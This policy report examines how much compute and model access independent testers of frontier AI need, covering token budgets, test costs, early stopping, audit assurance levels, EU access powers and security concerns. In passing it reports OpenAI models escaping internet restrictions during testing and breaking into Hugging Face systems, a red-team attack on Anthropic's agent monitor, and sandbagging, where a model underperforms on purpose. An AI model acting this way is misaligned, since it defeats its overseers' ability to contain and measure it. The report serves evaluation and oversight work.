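# Compute and model access for independent testing of frontier AI

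## What independent testing is, and why compute was proposed for it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, mostly in areas where its abilities could cause harm, and of how well its safeguards hold against people who try to bypass them. Developers run these tests themselves and publish some of the results when they release a model. Outsiders who want to check the results need both access to the model and compute, which is processing power for training or running AI models. In 2020 a large group of researchers proposed that governments pay for more compute at universities. The current, broader proposal would give auditors, academics and government AI institutes both compute and model access.

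*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes several kinds of test. The institute's testers put batches of questions to a model and have a second model grade the answers against rubrics written by experts. They also have the model work as an agent, using software tools to complete a multi-step task such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists probe the model by hand, which is called red teaming. In human trials, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with existing tools such as internet search, to measure how much the model adds. The automated tests take a few days, and the most thorough round takes several weeks. In all of these tests, the tester has to try to draw out the model's best performance with better prompts, better tools or extra training,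 because a low score may come from a weak test rather than a weak model.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, developers' internal teams usually test first whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, then whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. Specialist third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, also test models, as do academic groups, such as the Stanford team behind the HELM benchmark. Governments test too, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten members (nine countries and the European Union) in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). An auditor has a wider job than an evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or a company and "verification" for confirming that a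 specific claim is true. In the paper, a frontier AI audit does both, against relevant standards and with access to non-public information.

### Three uses of compute

Testers use compute in three ways, which differ mainly in whose chips do the work.

The most common form of independent testing uses inference (running a trained model to get output) through an API. The model stays on the developer's servers, the tester sends prompts over the internet, and the developer's chips do nearly all the computing. The tester mostly needs money or credits to pay for the text going in and out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most third-party tests of frontier models have taken this form.

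A tester can also run the model on its own machines. It needs the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and enough chips to hold and run them. The tester then no longer depends on the developer's servers or terms of use, and the developer cannot watch the tests.

Finally, a tester can retrain the model or read its internal calculations as it runs. Retraining on a small set of new examples (fine-tuning) can bring out abilities that the safeguards normally suppress. Both methods usually require the weights, though some developers let customers fine-tune through an API, which again runs on the developer's chips.

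So "giving testers compute" can mean different things. API credits pay for inference on a closed model. For the other two uses, a tester needs time on a public supercomputer, which helps only if the tester can also get the model's weights.

### The 2020 report

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made the fullest early case for providing compute for independent testing. Its 59 authors came from 30 institutions, including OpenAI, where lead author Miles Brundage then worked, and several universities and think tanks. Others had already called for public computing credits for academics, but this paper proposed them specifically for checking what companies say.

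When "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" was written, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles. None were binding, and outsiders mostly could not tell whether a company was following its own. The paper contrasted this with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, norms and technical institutions rather than on a manufacturer's publicity. It called for developers to make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely, without having to prove them.

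They then proposed ten mechanisms for making or checking such claims, in three groups:

| Group | Mechanism | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | A coalition sets up a task force on how to conduct and fund audits |
| Institutions | Red-team exercises | Developers run them and share their methods |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers pilot rewards for people who report flaws |
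| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers disclose more, partly through joint channels |
| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies write record-keeping requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Software | Interpretability | Developers and funders back research into how models work, aimed at risk assessment and auditing |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers share tools and common performance measures |
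| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia develop security features for AI chips |
| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | At least one lab accounts in detail for the compute behind a single project |
| Hardware | Compute support for academia | Government funders substantially increase computing power for academic researchers |

The last item was proposed because companies had far more computing power than universities. Many academics had left for industry partly for this reason, and those who stayed could not scrutinise claims about the largest systems. Under the proposal, academics would do the checking because they have no financial stake in the answer, and governments would pay because corporate donations of computing time rise and fall with a company's fortunes.

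They gave four uses for the extra compute. Academics could build open-source alternatives to commercial systems, and they could stress-test commercial models. They could also use AI systems to search other AI systems for failures, which may take a lot of computing as the tests become more adaptive. Finally, they could repeat a developer's training run to check whether it took the resources the developer reported. Only the stress tests and the automated searches are safety testing of an existing model, as evaluators now use the term. The other two uses involve training models, which is a much bigger undertaking.

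*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges weaknesses in the case for giving outside testers compute. It concedes that outsiders can do "black box" testing, by remote access to a running system, without much compute of their own, but argues that replicating a system locally could make testing easier and reveal more problems. A footnote adds that running a model takes less compute than training it, so it is not clear that a checker needs anything like the developer's resources. However, some models were already too big for one machine, and a checker may have to run a model many times. The paper makes the "conservative assumption" that more compute helps, while granting that in particular cases it may not. It also says that compute is no panacea and that the money could be spent on other things. It leaves open how much compute to provide, on what terms, and how to avoid relying too heavily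 on one provider.

The 2020 paper could treat largely open publication of research as the norm, so a well-equipped university might hope to rebuild a commercial model from its published description. That assumption is now outdated. By 2026 the details of how frontier systems work are largely opaque to outsiders, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (with the same lead author) acknowledge.

The 2020 paper also lists three limits on verification. Narrow properties are easier to check than the broad ones people care about, so a score on one safety test is easier to verify than a claim that a system is "safe". People may not check a claim even when they could. And when a claim is found to be false, the people it harms may lack the power to get anything changed.

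### From two mechanisms to one argument

Auditing and academic compute were separate proposals in 2020. OpenAI's summary of the ten mechanisms lists them first and last, with different people responsible for each. The auditing section proposes giving auditors privileged, secure access to private information and raises concerns about who will pay them, but it does not mention their computing needs. The compute section proposes giving academics chips, but not privileged access to commercial models.

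Later work treats access and compute together. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluations, requires technical access, enough compute for iterative, exploratory testing, sufficient time, and control over methods. The AI Security Institute describes a paper in which France's evaluation institute likewise lists compute, time, access and expertise among the things evaluators run short of.

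Set out in full, the argument for supplying compute to outside testers has five premises:

1. Developers' claims about their models need outside checking.
2. Checking them takes substantial compute.
3. Outsiders lack that compute.
4. With it, they could do the checking.
5. The supplier of the compute would not compromise their independence.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. The 2020 paper assumes the second more than it demonstrates it, and the fourth is false if a tester has ample compute but no access to the model.

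Independence in the fifth premise means freedom to choose the tests, run them, and publish results that the developer or the compute supplier may not welcome. Adan and colleagues use a similar definition but add that a tester should be able to continue from one model release to the next without anyone's approval. A tester with all these freedoms can still have a financial, political or ideological bias, a problem that *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) leaves partly to future research. Financial ties are the easiest to rule out. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators inside AI companies keep full editorial control, that no frontier developer own or govern them, and that they take no payment that depends on their findings.

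### Are developers' own tests enough?

Premises 2 to 5 depend on costs, access and contracts. Premise 1 can be tested immediately, and the case against it is fairly good.

Internal teams know their systems far better than outsiders do. They can test a model throughout training, including versions that are never released, and they already have the chips. The Frontier Model Forum stressed these advantages in August 2025. It added that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, that results are hard to compare because the field lacks technical standards, and that replicating a developer's tests takes considerable time and compute. Giving outsiders access also exposes trade secrets. Even UK AISI, which has an interest in promoting outside testing, wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. Rule-makers have mostly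 accepted self-assessment. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 90 of 136 provisions on evaluation provide for it, and 30 allow evaluation by an independent third party (some allow either).

Most of this shows that outsiders cannot replace internal testing, but Premise 1 requires only that they add something to it. The Forum itself says that third-party assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's own work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues give two reasons to expect outsiders to add something. First, developers cannot foresee every risk of what they build, and a close-knit team may stop voicing doubts. Second, developers are racing to release, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, says in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI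 Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

There is evidence that outside testers find safety problems. UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, originally the US AI Safety Institute), identified some before release that developers then fixed. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits the two institutes with "concrete improvements in our systems". A company has some interest in advertising good relations with government testers, but it is not especially flattering to admit that they found room for improvement. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.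 This was one pilot at one company, and it depended on access to internal systems. It supports premise 1 but provides little evidence about premise 2.

In the best-known failure of 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's own precautions were plainly not enough. But the usual kind of outside test would not have helped either because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, the trouble arose long before there was a finished model to test. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, though it hopes to do this kind of testing itself.

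Developers also have discretion over when outsiders test their models. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's promises it "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% on third-party replication for this reason. If the company chooses when it is tested, the incentive problem returns. Law has begun to narrow that discretion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to ensure that independent external evaluators test their models, and Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

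On balance, premise 1 holds in a modest form, which is that outside checks catch problems internal ones miss. It is less clear whether anyone then acts on them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues for the Belfer Center, reviewed 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Companies may fix flaws without saying so, so the figure probably overstates how often they do nothing. Still, companies' failure to act on findings is the third limit from 2020, and giving testers more compute would not remove it.

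## How much compute a test needs, and what a small budget misses

Premise 2 is that checking developers' claims takes substantial compute. When a model works as an agent on long tasks, the amount depends mostly on how many times the tester lets it attempt each task and how many tokens (word-pieces) it may use per attempt. If either limit is too low, a model can fail a test it is able to pass.

### Repeated attempts

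A language model's output is partly random, so it may fail a task once and solve it on the next try. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an ability shows up in each attempt with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail to show it is (1 − p)^k. An ability that shows up in 5% of attempts will appear at least once in ten attempts 40% of the time, and in fifty attempts 92% of the time. If it shows up in only 1% of attempts, fifty attempts reveal it about 40% of the time, and a tester needs about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Rare successes matter in safety testing because someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying.

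The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated network attacks. The model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. If the true success rate on "Cooling Tower" was 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing them all fail and missing the ability.

The independence assumption often fails. A 5% average over a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) may mean the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts add no information. Attempts also share the same prompt, tools and test environment, so one faulty tool can make all of them fail. If a task takes 30 million tokens and the tester stops every attempt at 10 million, p is zero no matter how many attempts the model gets.

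### Token budgets

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, examined how much capability tests with such limits miss. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private set of cyber tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a tool that condenses earlier work so a long attempt fits in the model's memory. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

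The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is a little over 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and the study covered only cyber tasks.

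*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to other fields. The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks with the same simple agent software. Each model tried each task five times without feedback and five times with feedback on whether its answer was right. The table compares the largest budget testers usually allow with the largest in the study.

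| Benchmark | Field | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
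| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A bigger budget does not always help. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from the same research programme, reports a gain of about 25% on them, but this is measured from a starting budget of 1 million tokens. HealthBench is a better counterexample, since its usual budget is tiny and raising it more than 600-fold barely changed the score. The institute's explanation is that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The gains in the first two rows varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve tasks.

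McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed data from UK AISI's cyber tests. On 71 short tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps, five models had up to 100 million tokens each, and three were still improving at the end. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably too weak to get further, while Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. According to AISI, no model completed the network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could complete it.

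If a model's performance is still rising when the test's compute budget runs out, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do. METR (2026) points out that if performance never levels off, a model's score at a "high" budget is not well defined. If a developer tests a model with a small budget and reports that it is below a danger threshold, an outside tester who repeats the test with the same budget will get a result that agrees, and both may be wrong.

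Small budgets are likely to miss more as models improve. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models could complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate. Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older ones, so a limit adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

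A tester with a fixed total budget must choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the share of questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the same split added only 3 percentage points on average, and three of the newer models did worse. Testers therefore need both large budgets and repeated attempts for long agentic tasks, which supports premise 2. They need much less compute for short question-and-answer tests.

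### What a test costs

The cost of inference is the number of tasks times the number of attempts per task times the price per attempt. In the March study, a run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 with ten attempts each, or $50,000 with fifty. Most of Irregular's runs cost up to $20, though a few of the hardest approached $100.

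UK AISI's hardest test to date does not cost much more. In December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that the network has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which would have cost about $2,000 in total if the average cost was close to the median.

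Other evaluators' bills vary widely:

- The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is less than $2 an attempt. However, one pass through GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 with a frontier model.
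- Running GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games cost $26,098, or $18,817 with an OpenAI tool that manages the model's context, R&D World reports.
- *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) put the hardest level of GAIA at $1,265 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $9 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at April 2025 prices.

The choice of model can thus change the price more than a hundredfold. The software around the model also affects the price. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold with the agent's configuration.

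These costs could grow quickly as tasks get longer. AISI mentions a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild an existing program. At the top price in the March study (nearly $60 for 50 million tokens), an attempt using 1 billion tokens would cost about $1,200, and a thousand such attempts would cost about $1.2 million. Falling prices per token would offset some of the increase.

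### Is money for inference the real shortage?

For a well-funded evaluator, building a test is usually a bigger expense than the compute to run it. UK AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range over four days, but Constantin reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm. In a comparison of people and AI agents, METR valued programmers' time at $150 an hour, according to The Decoder. At that rate, one person working full time for five months would cost about $120,000, or 60 times the estimated bill for the 12 runs. No attack on the range had succeeded before GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model both solved it the first time they were tested, so its builders will soon need a harder one.

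METR has a similar problem. Its February 2026 progress report says that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people 8 hours or less, so it has to build longer ones as models improve. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, but Understanding AI notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Running the same tasks more times would probably not narrow that interval much if the set has too few long ones.

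Expert time can also be the main input in hands-on security testing. In one AI Security Institute project, a model found a five-step route an ordinary user of a computer system could take to reach other users' data. The search cost under £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost under £1,000. Engineers still had to judge whether the route was real and how serious it was.

A tester can run many attempts side by side, but spending more money does little to shorten each one, which is awkward when access lasts only a few days. The median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

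For smaller groups, premise 3 holds even for ordinary inference. *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes rising benchmark prices as a burden on small academic teams, especially those that compare several models, and cites one benchmark whose makers spent $5,000 testing GPT-4 alone. *EarlyEval* (2026) says that a team developing an agent may test it dozens of times, so a few hundred dollars per pass becomes a substantial expense. A few thousand dollars in API credits could make a real difference to these groups.

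Retraining a model or studying its internal calculations requires chips rather than credits. Hugging Face reports that evaluating one new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations used in scientific machine learning, takes about 960 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or five days on eight of them. The full comparison of four designs takes 3,840 chip-hours, or 20 days on the same eight chips. The Well is not a safety test, and retraining a frontier model could take much more or much less. But a university without its own cluster is most likely to run short of compute when its tests involve this kind of work.

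Premise 3 is therefore too broad. Small groups often lack money for inference, and outsiders who want to retrain models may lack chips, but an institute that can spend five months building a single test can usually afford to run it.

### Spending compute more selectively

The main response to rising costs is to stop paying for attempts that add little information. Testers usually fix the number of attempts in advance, so they keep repeating tasks whose results are already clear and may run out of money before settling the uncertain ones. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that determines during a test when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method.

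After each batch of attempts, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the model's true success rate with a chosen probability (97% by default), given the data and the statistical model. It stops the test when the interval is narrower than a limit the tester has set. With a limit of 0.05, the estimate is precise to about 2.5 percentage points either way. It applies this rule both to repeated attempts at a single task and to a whole group of tasks. A second rule stops the test when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

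Early stopping is risky when successes are rare. If a model fails every attempt, the interval narrows to 5 points after about 70 failures, assuming all attempts are pooled and every success rate is equally likely at the start. But a model that succeeds 1% of the time has an even chance of failing 70 times in a row. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. Under the same assumptions, the tester then needs about 350 failures before stopping, and a model with a 1% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in that many attempts.

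Pilditch tested the tool, optstop, on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each question. Every test ran in full while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For pass/fail scoring, it would have cut attempts by 59% to 84%.

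These savings may not apply to the expensive tests. The trial included no benchmarks with long agentic tasks, and even the lowest success rate, about 5%, was too high to trigger the safeguard, which Pilditch checked separately. A tester whose budget covers only five attempts at a task has few to cut. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that leaner tests may save a smaller share, but that cutting even a few attempts is still worthwhile when each is long and costly.

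Other methods cut the number of tasks or the length of attempts. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) studies how to choose a smaller set of tasks. Such methods usually require an estimate of each task's difficulty, which testers rarely have for a new safety test. *EarlyEval* saves money by predicting the outcome of an attempt before it ends, but it could cut off attempts that would have succeeded late, like those in UK AISI's March study.

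Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is efficient, but it is a poor guide to the worst case because a determined attacker may be willing to spend more.

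AISI is also developing ways to forecast results at large token budgets from runs at small ones. The simplest would be to measure success at several small budgets and extend the curve. On The Last Ones, this would fail if the tester counted only complete attacks, since there were none below 30 million tokens. Counting completed steps instead gives a curve to extend. A forecast must also predict where the curve will flatten, which differs between models. Testers would still have to run each new model at the full budget on some tasks to check the forecast.

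## Access to the model: what computing power cannot replace

Premise 4 is that outsiders could check developers' claims if they had enough compute. One reason to doubt this is that they may not have access to the models. In June 2022, a US federal task force was designing the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give academics computing power and data. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, submitted that month for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit based in Oxford, Heim and Anderljung (2022) predicted that companies would increasingly keep their best models on their own servers and let others use them only through APIs. An academic with a large grant of chips would then have no frontier model to run on them.

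GovAI therefore wanted NAIRR to arrange model access as well. NAIRR would build a platform for using models through an API, including models that stayed on a developer's servers. Researchers could spend their compute budgets on any of these models, wherever they were hosted. NAIRR would also look for ways to get companies to take part, such as paying them or expecting anyone who trained a model on NAIRR chips to make it available.

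Compute for independent testing looked easier to provide than access to the models. Heim and Anderljung estimated that a published study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost about $24 in API fees, for 10,000 short prompts and answers. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, a companion blog post by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, allowed $100 for such a study and calculated that $9.5 million, roughly the cost of training one large model at the time, would give every AI PhD student in the United States $500, enough for five such studies. Long agentic tests now cost far more than $24, but the GovAI researchers were probably right to expect that the biggest challenge would be getting developers to provide access.

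### What each level of access reveals

If a model fails a test of whether it can write code for a cyberattack, it may lack the ability. It may also have failed because a filter blocked the answer, the developer trained it to refuse, the tester wrote poor prompts, or the model held back on purpose. Deeper access lets a tester rule out more of these explanations.

Black-box testing through a public API can show whether the released product's safeguards hold, but often not why a model failed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises the problems: testers can try only a limited number of inputs, their choice of inputs can bias the results, and they may misjudge the causes of a model's behaviour because they don't know its design. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues against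 relying on black-box testing and concludes that rigorous audits may need access to the model's internals and to information about how the developer built it.

A pre-release API lets the tester find problems while the developer can still fix them. The developer may also provide several versions of the model, its written reasoning, and the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token.

If the developer also switches off the filters, the tester can see what they were blocking. Some developers have a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Brundage and colleagues recommend using such versions to estimate the worst case, in which the safeguards fail completely.

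Testers can go further by fine-tuning the model through the developer's API. If a short round of fine-tuning is enough for the model to pass the test, it was probably close to having the ability already. OpenAI already offered this kind of access in 2022, charging $120 to fine-tune GPT-3 on a million tokens.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study a model's internals for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". Anderljung and colleagues note that a developer can let outsiders do this remotely without giving them the weights.

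With the weights, a tester can do all of this without asking permission, as often as its chips allow.

| Access | Whose chips run the model | What outside funding or compute adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public API | The developer's | Credits buy more attempts, up to the rate limit |
| Pre-release API | The developer's | Credits buy more attempts, if the developer allows enough time and a high enough rate |
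| Version without safeguards | The developer's | The same, once the developer agrees to supply it |
| Retraining through the developer | The developer's | Credits pay for the training and for testing the result |
| Remote view of the internals | The developer's | Some chips may help to analyse the data |
| Weights | The tester's, or those of a host such as a public supercomputer | Chips are essential |

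Premise 4 can hold for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but it is false as stated for closed models. Although testers can use credits to make more attempts, only the developer can raise the rate limit, switch off the safeguards or give them access to the model's internals.

### Testing on the developer's terms

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share a single API connection, and its usage cap stops them from running large or thorough tests in the time they have.

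The previous section's example of 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000 and, at 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 50 billion tokens. Under a hypothetical cap of 1 million tokens per minute, the test would take almost five weeks, or almost six months if five testers shared the cap equally. In three days, a tester that didn't have to share the cap could finish about 86 of the 1,000 attempts. It could fit in more by shortening them, but that can hide abilities the model has.

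Axios does not say how many testers described these conditions or which companies they were dealing with, but other sources offer some support. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 UK government paper that found evaluators "struggle to access the information they need", and research showing that access policies vary widely between companies.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short and API access is limited because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said. This is also a problem for premise 5, since a tester who expects to need access to the next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, and paying for the tester's compute would not remove that reason.

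### How much access an auditor should have

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Higher levels require more access and time. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column shows when they thought, as of January 2026, each level would be feasible.

| Level | Duration | Main access to AI systems | Estimated cost | Feasible |
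| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Partial view of the internals, ability to remove all safeguards, records of compute use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and detailed compute records | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
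| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections of hardware and sites | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything it cannot test through the API. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not those that only sophisticated methods bring out. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. This should expose sloppy work and selective reporting. AAL-3 should reveal most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 is meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors, and the paper compares it to verifying an arms control treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal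 for the leading companies.

Compute is probably a small part of an audit's cost at the lower levels. Even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost about 150 times as much as UK AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, although an audit would include many tests. The paper says that auditors should have enough compute to run tests in parallel and repeat them. But much of what separates the levels is information that testing cannot supply. For example, a company may have internal models with fewer safeguards than its public ones, and an auditor could not learn that they exist by testing the public model.

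The industry is more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) supports "appropriate access", meaning that assessors get the minimum information they need while training data and weights stay protected. Assessors would have to show that they can protect confidential information before receiving it. The report accepts that a version of the model with limited safety training may be useful for some tests, and it lists computing resources among the issues the field still needs to resolve.

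Giving people no more access than they need is ordinary security practice, and Hurel and colleagues also recommend it. But the Forum lets developers decide the depth of access, which gives them some control over what a test can find. Brundage and colleagues would instead let auditors set their own criteria, send disputes over access to independent mediation, and have auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

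### Access by legal order

The EU's regulator can demand access to a model instead of relying on the provider to grant it voluntarily. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model when it has too little information to tell whether the provider is complying with the Act, or when it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing and may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that does not comply.

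The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, under which the Commission may ask for the weights, access to the servers that host the model, and any access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can require the provider to turn off logging that would record the tests. It can also specify a minimum speed and throughput, which addresses the rate limits that testers described to Axios. For a closed model, setting this minimum is a more direct remedy than giving the tester chips, because the provider has to supply the computing capacity.

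The power is new and fairly narrow. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* gives the power's start date as 2 August 2026, and it is unclear whether the Commission has used it yet. The power does not help academics or auditors whom the Commission has not appointed. It also allows evaluations but does not require them, so it does not guarantee that someone tests each new model before release.

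Other outside evaluators of models in the EU have to rely on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Hurel and colleagues, companies that sign it commit to giving evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to the model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. But the code does not define "sufficient", so developers and testers can still disagree about whether three days is enough.

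### The security objection

Developers have a serious reason to limit access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back. Giving more people access to the weights creates more chances for a spy or criminal to steal them, or for a careless employee to leak them.

Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, tried to map these risks. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including some from AI companies. In a matrix, they rated each kind of access as a low, medium or high risk for each kind of harm. Permission to read the model's internals is a high risk for theft, and permission to change them is the riskiest overall, since an intruder could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Even ordinary prompting is a medium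 risk for theft, because a competitor can train a copy on the model's answers.

These ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of theft, and Google supported the project. The paper calls them indicative and says some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of its real examples did not involve evaluators. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The objection is therefore strong against handing out weights, but much weaker against providing a version without safeguards that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can cut off access at any time.

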